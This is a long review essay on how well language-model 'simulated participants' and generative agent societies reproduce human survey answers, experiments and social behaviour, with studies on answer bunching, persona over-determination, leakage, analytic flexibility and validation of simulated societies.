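*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) is an open platform that reconstructs published experiments from beginning to end and runs them with simulated participants, whose design the user can change. A researcher can therefore keep the model the same and test whether, say, a longer biography makes its behavior more human. The platform scores the participants on hypotheses about behavior that human experiments have supported. Current agents fell short of human-like behavior, in ways specific enough to help diagnose their flaws.

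Such a platform needs experiments in which real people didn't react to the treatment, as well as hypotheses that held up in people. A simulated participant that reacts to every treatment would confirm many of those hypotheses, and only the experiments in which people didn't react would reveal the flaw.

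## Why do simulated people differ from real ones in systematic ways?

Simulated answers vary too little, which helps explain the false alarms in simulated experiments. Researchers have traced this and several other systematic errors to particular steps in training or prompting a model.

### Answers bunch around the most likely one

In pre-training, a model does best by matching the proportions in its training text, but post-training often rewards it for sticking to one answer. If a grader prefers answer A 70% of the time and B the rest, a model that always gives A satisfies the grader 70% of the time, while a model that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time satisfies the grader only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Jang and colleagues point out that rewards of this kind make it optimal to repeat the best answer.

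To separate the effects of post-training from those of prompting, the researchers kept the prompts fixed and changed the model. OLMo-2 suits this test because its developer released a version from each stage of training. When the prompt asked for answers in stated proportions, the base model's error was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). The error grew to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three successive stages of post-training. Extra training of other kinds didn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, but not as an assistant, had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than its base model's 0.20. The assistant version had an error of 0.54.

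In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) measured the same loss on the World Values Survey with personas from twelve countries. The measure was the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones, so the ideal is 1. The base model Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22, so its answers were too spread out. After the first stage of post-training the ratio fell to 0.59, and later stages barely changed it. The share of individual answers the model got right rose by less than one point.

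The way a model is prompted also contributes to these differences. Jang and colleagues tried seven ways of getting GPT-4o to produce the right proportions one answer at a time, such as pointing out its bias or having it reason step by step, and the average error never fell below 0.43. When they asked it to write out the proportions in a single reply, the error was 0.03, though that task is easy if the prompt has already stated the proportions. Their comparison with Pew's surveys is better evidence, because the model had no percentages to copy and asking for the proportions in a single reply still halved the error.

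Raising the temperature hardly helps, because the most likely answer is too far ahead of the others. On some tasks GPT-4o would have needed a temperature near 17, but the maximum is 2. For simulations that need a separate answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and varied the wording of the question from one persona to the next. This reduced the distance to Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36.

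Using base models instead of post-trained ones has drawbacks. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models were more accurate on questions where people disagree, but less accurate where people agree. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that base models also give many more invalid answers and that their responses are brittle.

Training a model further on survey answers can make the bunching worse. After such training, Ziaei's most accurate model got 57.9% of answers right, up from 49.7%, but the spread of its answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50 of the human level. Scoring by accuracy encourages this, because giving everyone in a country that country's most common answer would be right 63.2% of the time, with no spread.

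### Groups described from the outside

The loss of spread varied widely by country. Ziaei's most accurate model kept 70% to 87% of the human spread for rich Western countries but only 11% for Nigeria, where the simulated people gave nearly identical answers. When Ziaei replaced some of the model's answers with answers from a less heavily trained source, Nigeria's figure rose only to 36%.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, studied how models portray groups and how much the simulated members of a group vary. They recruited 3,200 Americans and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then prompted four language models to speak as a member of the group and checked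 which set of answers the models' responses were closer to.

The models often sounded more like the outsiders when describing what it is like to live in America as a member of the group. They did so in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 of 24 for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for white people. When speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote, "My perspectives are rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". A blind person is more likely to just talk about border policy, though sighted people may expect blindness to shape someone's view of it in this way. The models showed no such tendency on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

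Wang and colleagues attribute this to how people write. People rarely state their own race or eyesight, so a text containing the words "a blind person" may well have been written by someone who isn't blind. A prompt with that label therefore draws more on writing about blind people than on writing by them. As a partial remedy, they replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, because people's names often appear with what they write. This usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, but it helped less with white personas.

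The models also showed less variety within each group than real people did. In 100 answers about a topic, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Simulated non-binary people repeatedly described others ignoring their pronouns, while one real participant explained that he used both "he" and "they". When GPT-4's temperature was raised to 1.4, it produced gibberish but still didn't match the variety of human answers.

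Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because log loss is lowest when a model matches the true proportions, and Ziaei's base model spread its answers too widely. A more likely cause is that all four models in Wang's study had some training as assistants. Those models date from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but text in which people identify themselves is still scarce.

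### The persona decides too much

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, show why adding detail to a persona may not restore variety. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts, including country, age, income and 21 personal values, such as how much the person cares about nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions that the real person had also answered.

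The researchers measured how well the 31 facts predict each set of answers. In this table, 1 stands for all the variance in real people's answers to a question, and the figures are averages over the 15 questions:

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance that the persona predicts | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

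Real people with the same profile disagree a lot, because the profile omits most of what shapes their views. The profile determines the models' answers much more strictly. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.

This error is separate from the narrow spread and can have the opposite effect on variance. On whether children should learn obedience, the variance that the personas produced was 1.22 times the total variance among real people. A researcher who only checked whether answers varied enough would have missed the error.

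Over-determination helps explain why simulations do better on averages than on individuals. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the estimated average answer of real people with the same profile. Real people's own answers correlated with that average at only 0.44, because each person differs from it in some way. But Gemini's answers correlated at 0.28 with those of the particular person behind the persona.

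The models also gave the most weight to whichever fact in the profile sounded most like the question, even when another fact better predicted real people's answers. Country was the best predictor of how responsible real people feel for reducing climate change. It accounted for 32% of what the profile could predict, while caring for nature accounted for 25%. In GPT-5-mini's answers, caring for nature accounted for 62%.

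Neither of the two remedies tested made simulated people vary as real individuals do. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question three times added variation equal to only 12% of what the profile leaves unexplained in real people. Removing the three most influential facts for each question cut the persona's influence by about half, but the model then relied on a few of the remaining facts.

Both models' average answers also differed from people's, usually in the same direction. About 20% of the real respondents were "not at all interested" in politics, but only 0.1% of the simulated ones were. A richer persona can't easily correct this, because the models picked "quite interested" for almost everyone.

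The list of values always came last, directly before the question, which may have increased the influence of values. Suchecki and Florès did not test other orders.

### The order of the facts

The order in which a prompt lists facts about a person can considerably change the simulated answers. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 Americans in 100 random orders, changing nothing else in the prompt, and asked for each person's view on 30 policies. On 13 of the policies, the highest and lowest estimates of support were at least 10 points apart. Support for joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, ranged from 44% to 58%, so the order could decide whether the policy had a majority. The largest gap was 20 points, on abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life.

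The gap between the extremes of 100 runs overstates the typical variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points. Some of that variation would have occurred even with a fixed order if the software drew answers at random. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. Still, the design isolates an error that real surveys don't have. People react to the order of questions, but their opinion of a trade agreement doesn't depend on the order in which a researcher records their age and party.

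The way a language model computes its next token doesn't guarantee the same result when the same facts come in a different order. Researchers don't yet know why particular orders favour particular answers, but they can randomise the order for each persona so that one arbitrary choice doesn't shift the entire sample. Jang and colleagues make use of the same sensitivity by shuffling answer options.

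Shor and colleagues also conclude that simulations get much worse for uncommon groups, especially Black Republicans. Their figures for GPT-3.5 support this only in part. The model correctly predicted which side most Black Republicans took on half of the policies, compared with 80% for all Republicans. But its average error in the level of support was slightly smaller for Black Republicans, at 26.9 points against 29.5. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, and when a group is closely divided, an error of the same size is more likely to put the predicted majority on the wrong side. The safer conclusion is that GPT-3.5 predicted Republicans' views poorly in general. Shor and colleagues found that models relied heavily on a persona's party, which is another example of over-determination.

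### A new price in a different shop

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, identified an error that changes with the treatment, so it doesn't cancel out when researchers compare conditions. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal price, and they surveyed about 1,000 Americans. As the price rose, fewer people said they would buy, while the simulated shoppers became more likely to buy at first and then less likely. The simulated pattern remained when the researchers left out the price of zero.

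To find out why, they had the model fill in details the prompt left open. When the product cost more, the model gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date. These guesses are reasonable, since a $12 bag of coffee is more likely to be in an expensive shop, where the other coffee costs more too. But the experiment is supposed to change only the product's price.

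An invented example shows the damage. The table gives the chance that a shopper buys a bag of coffee:

| Price of the coffee | In an ordinary shop | In an expensive shop |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 60% | 80% |
| $12 | 20% | 60% |

In a real experiment, half of the shoppers are in each kind of shop whatever price they see. Sales are 70% at $8 and 40% at $12, a fall of 30 points. Now let the model place 90% of its shoppers in an ordinary shop when it reads "$8" and 90% in an expensive shop when it reads "$12". Simulated sales are 62% at $8 (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 80) and 56% at $12 (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 60). The fall is only six points, and the company would conclude that it can raise the price with little loss. In general terms:

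simulation: P(buy | price) = sum over shops of P(buy | price, shop) × P(shop | price)

experiment: P(buy | do(price)) = sum over shops of P(buy | price, shop) × P(shop)

The "do" means that someone sets the price instead of observing it. Random assignment normally makes the second formula apply, because the shopper and the shop exist before the researcher picks a price. In a simulation, the model generates the shop after receiving the price, so the shop is not independent of the price.

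Adding demographic details to the prompt improved the simulated results but didn't remove the problem, and stating the competitor's price created a new one. Simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competing drink and refused if it cost more, as if nobody had a favourite brand. A fact in the prompt influences simulated customers more than it would influence real customers in a shop. When Gui and Toubia added psychological traits one after another, the error first fell and then rose.

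Telling the model about the experiment, including the range from which the price was randomly drawn, worked better. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the predicted chance of buying fell from 0.53 to 0.40, and the error fell for every model tested, by 1% to more than 60%. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what customers would do, so the information about random prices may not explain all of the improvement. Direct forecasts of experiments, like those Vivalt collected, have both features, which may be one reason they get effect sizes roughly right.

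### Results the model has already read

Training leakage makes a simulation look more accurate than it will be on a new question. Suppose a model correctly predicts 95% of the effects in studies covered by its training data and 60% of those in other studies. If its training data covers four-fifths of the studies in an archive, it will score 88% on that archive. The council's message about the driving charge is new, so the 60% figure applies to it. Leakage can also make a model repeat a famous study's finding when people no longer behave that way.

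It is hard to say how much of the simulations' apparent success comes from leakage, where the model has already seen a study's results in its training data. Digital twins reproduced a famous default effect but missed a new one, which suggests that leakage matters. However, GPT-4's predictions correlated highly with the results of unpublished experiments, which shows that a model can do well without leakage.

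Verasight's simulation did well on approval of President Trump and worst on a question about US action in Venezuela that happened after the model was trained. This contrast suggests leakage but doesn't prove it. Party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variance in Trump approval, so a model with no polls in its training data could still predict it well from those traits. The simulation was also off by 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, even though Americans have debated it for decades.

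Rewording an old study reduces the risk that a model will repeat results from its training data, but doesn't eliminate it. Testing on results that became public only after the model's training cutoff, as Vivalt did, is much safer. Shor and colleagues instead picked a 2021 survey so that every model would have data from that period. Any leakage would have made the models look more accurate, but their errors were still large.

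### Many ways to build a sample

A researcher who makes a silicon sample has to choose a model, a temperature, a set of facts about each persona and a way of presenting the questions. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tried 252 combinations of reasonable choices. Each simulated the same 85 people answering two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real participants and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the silicon samples.

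Small changes in settings could have large effects. The most accurate combination of settings used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. At a temperature of 0.5 the correlation disappeared, and at 1.5 it was −0.18. No combination was best for all purposes, because those that ranked people better tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation.

Samples of 85 people are noisy, so Cummins split the real participants into halves and compared them. The correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost the same as the typical error of the silicon samples (0.26). So the silicon samples were not much worse than a very small human sample. But a researcher with a language model can keep generating new correlations, instead of having only one to report as with human data.

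This makes it easy to find a desired result without making up data. If one combination in 20 shows a strong link and the results are independent, someone who tries 20 combinations has a 64% chance of finding at least one strong link (1 − 0.95²⁰). Cummins also used 66 alternative combinations to rerun part of the study in which Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon samples. Agreement between simulated and human patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

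Preregistration means publicly committing to one combination of settings before seeing any results. This stops the researcher from choosing a combination because of the result it gives, but the chosen combination may still be one that gives −0.40. Reporting every combination avoids this problem because readers can see that the results range from −0.40 to 0.78. That range shows that the answer depends mostly on the settings, so the simulation supports no conclusion about the link. If nearly all the results had been between 0.2 and 0.3, readers could at least have ruled out the settings as the source of the result. The combinations could still share an error, so even results that agree need to be checked against real people.

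When some human data exist, the two approaches work well together. A researcher can use half of the data to choose a combination, register it, and test it on the other half. Others can repeat the test only if they have the same model, and a company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. This is one reason *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, a guide for psychologists, makes open-weight models the default.

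### What newer models have changed

Newer models bunch their answers less, though progress is uneven. Jang and colleagues asked models for a random whole number from 1 to 100. GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of runs, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up in 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time. GPT-5.4 still missed the stated proportions by more than 0.2 in three of five sets. On the World Values Survey, GPT-5.4-mini's answers had 65% of the human spread and GPT-4o's had 58%, a difference well within the margin of error. Park and colleagues' twins came closer to the human spread with Claude Opus 5.5, but those twins were given long interviews and survey records.

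Models have improved less at simulating people's opinions than their general abilities would suggest. In Shor and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini matched 70.5% of individual answers and the much older GPT-3.5 matched 69.9%. GPT-5-mini's average error in overall support was larger, at 14.0 points against about 10 for GPT-3.5. Verasight's simulations with GPT-5.2 were off by an average of 14.5 points across 52 questions on subjects such as health care, education and technology. Having the model reason through each persona before answering cut the error of Verasight's later system from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Pew, however, found that setting a model to reason for longer made little difference to how often it matched real answers.

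Suchecki and Florès still found strong over-determination in their October 2026 tests, but they used two inexpensive models, and the most capable ones might do better. Analytic flexibility grows with each release because every new model adds more combinations to choose from.

Errors caused by unstated context are the hardest to fix with better models. Gui and Toubia's prompt could mean "What happens if we set the price at $12?" or "What happens in shops where the price is $12?", and the correct answers differ. A model that gives the same answer to both questions must get one wrong, however capable it is, so the researcher has to make clear which question is meant.

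## What can a simulated society show about a real one?

In most simulated surveys and experiments, each persona answers alone. In a generative social simulation, what one agent says becomes part of another agent's prompt, so the group can behave in ways that no single agent was asked about. The council might use one to find out whether a rumour about the driving charge would spread. But errors in individual agents' behaviour can also build up as they interact.

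### A town of 25 agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known simulated society, a town called Smallville with 25 residents. Each resident started as a one-paragraph description of their job, habits and relationships. GPT-3.5 wrote everything the residents said and did. The model could take in only a limited amount of text at once, so another program chose which parts of a resident's past to include in each prompt.

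The program keeps a memory stream for each agent, a time-stamped list in plain English of what the agent has observed, such as "The refrigerator is empty". When the agent has to act, the program scores every memory and puts the highest-scoring ones in the prompt:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory forms. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program rescales each score to between 0 and 1 before adding them up.

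Suppose someone asks Isabella, who works at the café, about her plans for Valentine's Day. Her memory of deciding to hold a party might score 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.3, while her memory of wiping a table a minute ago might score 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The party memory is more likely to go into the prompt, although the table memory is more recent.

The program has the model reflect when enough important things have happened, which is two or three times a day. The model reads the agent's 100 latest memories, proposes three questions that could be answered from them, and draws conclusions from the memories relevant to each question. The program then adds the conclusions to the memory stream. A student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with Maria, who shares his interest in research, when he had reflections to draw on, but without them he chose a dormitory neighbour he often met but barely knew.

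The model also writes a plan for each agent's day, first in broad steps and then in blocks of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch is a plausible activity at each of those times. Agents can change their plans when they notice something new.

### Believable and accurate are different things

To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. Some answers came from versions with parts of the design removed, and others from online workers who wrote in character after watching a replay of the agent's life. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings like those of chess players:

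| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.9 |
| No reflection | 26.9 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.6 |
| Human workers writing in character | 23.0 |
| No memories, reflection or planning | 21.2 |

The ratings are good evidence that each part of the design made the agents more believable, but not that the agents behave like people. Three of the AI versions were rated above answers written by real people, so a high rating can't mean that an answer is close to human writing. The judges could check whether an answer fitted a character's history, but they had no real person to compare the agent with.

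### One planted party

The researchers gave Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's party at the café and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else about the party. Isabella invited people she met, Maria helped her decorate, and Maria asked Klaus to come with her. After two game days, 13 of the 25 agents, including Isabella, knew about the party. The researchers confirmed this by finding the conversation in which each agent heard about it. Five of the 12 invited agents came. Of the other seven, three said they were busy, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

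This shows that agents with this design can spread news and meet at an agreed place and time without a script. One run is enough to show that, because the claim is about what the agents can do. The run is very weak evidence about real towns, because Park and colleagues didn't compare Smallville with one, and a single run can't show whether 13 was typical or a fluke.

Another reason to expect the wrong number is that the agents were too agreeable. Park and colleagues suspect that post-training caused this. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for the party, even a Shakespeare reading that didn't suit her character, and later said she was very interested in literature.

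A modest error of this kind about individuals can matter more in a group than in a survey. Suppose that each real resident who hears a rumour passes it on to 0.8 new people on average. Starting from one person, it will reach about five people (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)) and die out. If simulated residents are chattier and pass it on to 1.2 new people, each wave is larger than the last, and the rumour keeps spreading until most of the town has heard it.

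Simulating individuals accurately might not be enough to simulate a society. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that group behavior also depends on the agents' surroundings, who is exposed to what, the order in which agents act and how the simulation starts.

### Many rules, one pattern

Researchers simulated societies long before language models existed. They used agent-based models, in which the researcher writes the rules each agent follows. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, agents move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Anyone can read that rule, change "too few" from a third to a half, and run the model again.

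The known weakness of these models is that many different rules can produce the same pattern, so a map of a segregated town can't show whether residents' preferences or banks' lending rules divided it. One response is pattern-oriented modelling, which compares a model with several observed patterns at once. A rule that produces the right map may still be wrong about which families moved first, or about what happened after the lending laws changed.

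Language models make the rules harder to inspect. As *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out, the rule that governs a generative agent's decisions is hidden in the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A researcher can tell the agents to be "slightly more tolerant", but can't know what else those words change. The training data probably also includes descriptions of Schelling's work, so a simulated town might become segregated because of the agents' preferences, because of stereotypes about the groups, or because the model reproduces the outcome in those descriptions.

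*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a case where agents roughly reproduced a group's behaviour without reproducing how its members made decisions. It compares agents run by Meta's Llama 4 with people in an earlier experiment on cooperation. In both groups, cooperation declined early and then stabilised. But the agents differed from people in how their choices depended on what had happened before, and they varied less in how willing they were to cooperate. Other families of models produced markedly different levels of cooperation. The effect of a new rule, such as a fine for not cooperating, would depend on how individuals respond, so the similar group pattern is not enough reason to trust these agents to predict it.

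The members of a simulated community can be far less varied than real people. In *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), which simulates how trust builds and collapses, the agents' responses varied only one-twentieth as much as those of real populations.

### How researchers check simulated societies

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents were meant to reproduce human social behavior. Fifteen of the studies relied entirely on subjective checks, and 22 used them as their main form of validation. In a subjective check, people might judge whether the agents seem realistic, or researchers might argue that the results resemble a well-known social pattern. Some studies had a language model judge its own output or another model's. Most of the studies reported a single simulation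 run.

A single researcher classified the studies, and another might have classified a few borderline cases differently. The review also found some progress, since about half of the studies made an objective comparison with outside data, and older agent-based models often lacked one.

Larooij and Törnberg set three minimum requirements for checking a simulation. The check must concern the outcome or mechanism the simulation is meant to explain, it must use human data, and the result must hold across several runs. Many objective checks fail the first requirement. For example, if a simulation is supposed to show how a feed algorithm affects political division, knowing that its posts are written like real ones doesn't help much.

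A simulation's resemblance to a known pattern can also hide a large error. One reviewed study simulated the herd effect on Reddit, in which early likes or dislikes influence later reactions. The effect appeared, but it was stronger among the agents than among people.

Cost may explain why some simulations were run only once. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that one run of a simple simulation with 100 agents cost $5 at OpenAI's lowest price in June 2025. Testing ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and would have cost $5,000.

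The review covers papers found up to March 2025, and the field has grown quickly since. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone, and argues that far too little is still being done about the lack of validation. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* reviewed 21 studies and found that most checked whether the agents' average behavior matched people's, but fewer checked whether behavior varied enough between agents.

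### Conventions among AI agents

Validating a simulation against people matters less when researchers are studying the agents themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied how groups of AI agents form conventions, and explicitly did not treat the agents as stand-ins for people.

Researchers had 24 copies of the same model play a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters but didn't mention the larger group. The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with every model the whole group came to use a single letter. With all but the oldest model, this happened within 15 rounds.

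Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents seemed to have no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. But after failing with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 84.8% of the time, while after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third encounter, agents were choosing M 56.3% of the time, and its lead grew with further encounters. Testing the agents individually, before they had any history, would have missed this bias.

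The researchers then added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share of the group needed ranged from 2%, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The settings differed somewhat between models, including how much the agents remembered, so not all of the range is due to the models. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even without any added agents.

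Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models could have learned the outcome from their training data. When they showed a model the instructions, it identified a coordination game and predicted that the players would settle on one choice. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that the models they questioned all treated the game as having only two players. If every pair had stuck with its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. Published research also doesn't specify which letter should win, and a model that was only reproducing a learned pattern of agreement shouldn't abandon a convention because a minority uses another letter.

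For claims about AI agents, I think — as an observation about the evidence, not about the researchers — this dispute matters little.

Even if an agent coordinates because its training data described coordination games, it still coordinates, and it may do the same when companies put many such agents to work together. This doesn't establish how far the result applies to newer models, mixed groups, or conventions more serious than the choice of a letter.

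Leakage is a serious problem for claims about people, but the study would be weak evidence for them even without it. In their second encounter, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. People may be much less predictable. The tipping points also vary too much between models, from 2% to 67%. Experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%, and a range that wide could neither have predicted that figure nor cast doubt on it.

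### A social network that resisted repair

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) wanted to learn about people. They built a simple social network of 500 agents with personas drawn from respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES). They used GPT-4o-mini to determine what the agents posted, what they reposted and whom they followed. Each agent saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts it followed and five from others, and popular posts were more likely to appear.

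Over five runs of 10,000 steps, the network developed three familiar problems. Agents mostly followed their own side, with about 92% of ties falling within a party (an average score of −0.84 on an index of cross-party ties). Attention was very unequal, with the top 10% of users holding 75% to 80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11.

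Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, in more extreme forms than a real platform would be likely to adopt:

| Remedy | Following one's own side | Inequality of attention | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show other accounts' posts in order of time | No improvement | Much lower | Larger |
| Play down popular posts | Little change | Lower | Little change |
| Show more posts from the other side | Little change | Little change | Little change |
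| Favour empathetic, well-reasoned posts | Slightly less | Slightly higher | Much smaller |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide user biographies | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Favouring empathetic posts reduced division the most, but it only lowered the share of ties within a party from about 92% to 87%. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems may come from how networks grow through emotional reposting, and that changing the algorithm may therefore not be enough.

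The simulation only partly supports the paper's claim that these problems arise without recommendation algorithms. The basic version did recommend popular posts, and removing that feature cut the Gini coefficient for followers, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, from 0.83 to 0.51. So the algorithm caused much of the inequality in this simulation, but it doesn't seem to have caused the division, which remained without it.

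The agents may also have been unable to respond to some remedies as people would. Language models tend to rely too heavily on a persona's party. If these agents chose whom to follow mainly by party, they would have kept following their own side whatever the feed showed them. Such a remedy would then have failed in the simulation whether or not it would work on people, so its failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Hiding biographies doesn't rule this out, because each agent's own persona still included its politics.

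The extreme versions of the remedies would give an upper limit on the real effects only if the agents responded at least as strongly as people do. Two other models produced the same broad patterns, but their agents could also respond less strongly than people. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point for further inquiry. They also note that the simulation omits the user's experience, so it can't show whether people would enjoy the changed platform or leave it.

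The results are better evidence about networks of AI agents. They show that agents run by GPT-4o-mini and given American political personas divide by party and concentrate their attention on a few accounts. This has some practical relevance because social networks of language-model agents already exist outside the laboratory, though those agents may have quite different instructions.

A more modest use of simulation is to choose what to test on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses a simulation to compare several possible platform changes before human testing, because trials with real users are slow and expensive, and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access.

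### Checks against real groups

*ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one of the most thorough recent checks, compares three simulations with observed outcomes. Its system turns a written request into a simulation and can draw the simulated people, places and social ties from real data.

The first test concerned the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026, which took place after the models' training cutoffs. The researchers also turned off the system's web research. They gave each of the 73 constituencies 60 agents based on census data, and compared the results with a version that shuffled the same agents between constituencies. They measured error as the share of votes that would have to move to another party to match the real result. The error was 16.9 points with the agents shuffled and 9.1 points with them in the right constituencies. Correct placement reduced the error in 68 constituencies.

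This is good evidence that local census data improve the simulation, but shuffled agents are easy to beat. A forecast based on each constituency's previous result and recent national polls would be a harder comparison. The paper also appeared six months after the vote, so the researchers could have known the result when they made their design choices. The 43,800 reported decisions amount to one per agent, so the test was closer to a silicon sample than to a society in which people influence each other.

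The second simulation, of road traffic during a storm in Finland, was less accurate. Local data on roads and weather reduced the average error in traffic flow only from 37.1 to 33.1 points.

Interaction mattered most in the third study, which simulated how news of the Higgs boson spread online among 768 agents. Using the real network of ties lowered a combined measure of error by 28% compared with a random network of the same size. The prompts did not reveal what the news was about, which reduced the risk of leakage. But the network came from the same event, so if its ties record who passed the news to whom, the simulation already contained part of the result it was meant to reproduce.

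He and colleagues also ran 13 simulations with a total of 25 million agents. The scores mainly measured whether each program worked and matched the request, so they are not evidence that the simulated events resemble real ones.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would have a simulation predict a group outcome that nobody used in building it. Suppose a social media company plans to switch some of its communities, chosen at random, to a chronological feed. Before the trial, researchers could simulate each community many times and publish the predicted change in how many people follow someone from the other political party. They could then compare the predictions with the trial's results.

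The simulation would have to beat simpler forecasts, such as one of no change or one from an agent-based model with two or three written rules. It should also beat a version in which the same agents never interact, because otherwise simulating a society adds nothing to a silicon sample.

The number of communities matters more than the number of agents, because each community provides only one outcome. A simulation of a million people might correctly predict whether division will rise or fall in one community, but a coin toss would do so half the time. Ten correct predictions out of ten would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries, if the communities were independent.

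Such a trial could also test explanations. If the researchers recorded who followed whom after seeing which posts, they could check whether the agents had reached the right total for the same reasons as people. *SocioVerse2* (2026), which describes a large simulation system, acknowledges that comparing two versions of a simulated world shows only what follows from the model's assumptions, and that claims about real causes need outside evidence.

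## Can a simulation inform us where no human data exist?

A trial on a real social network would eventually show whether the simulated communities had behaved like real ones, but many of the questions for which simulation is most attractive will never be tested on real people. Researchers can't survey people who lived before opinion polls, recruit presidents for experiments, or get ethical approval to find out how cruel prison guards can become. Hullman and colleagues list proposals to simulate all three, as well as responses to surveys too long for a person to finish.

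The simulations in these proposals add little when researchers already have human answers to the same question. Without human answers, researchers don't know how often the method is right, so they have no numbers to put into the likelihood ratio. The council could take its 80% and 20% from past polls, but a historian who simulates medieval peasants has no polls of peasants. In the very long survey, real people would be exhausted by question 900, so it isn't clear what a correct simulated answer to it would be.

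### Checking a nearby case

The usual approach is to check the simulation on a case where human data exist and then extend it to a similar case where they don't. Hullman and colleagues attribute this approach to Kozlowski and Evans, who suggested in 2025 that a good match in one setting may be enough to justify using models in settings that researchers can't observe. Cross, Haber and Yamins did this in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*. They identified which components their agents needed to reproduce the human behavior reported in two landmark papers on social dilemmas, where each person's interest conflicts with the group's, and then used the agents to make new predictions.

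The approach depends on what happens to the error between the two cases:

error in the new case = error in the checked case + change in error

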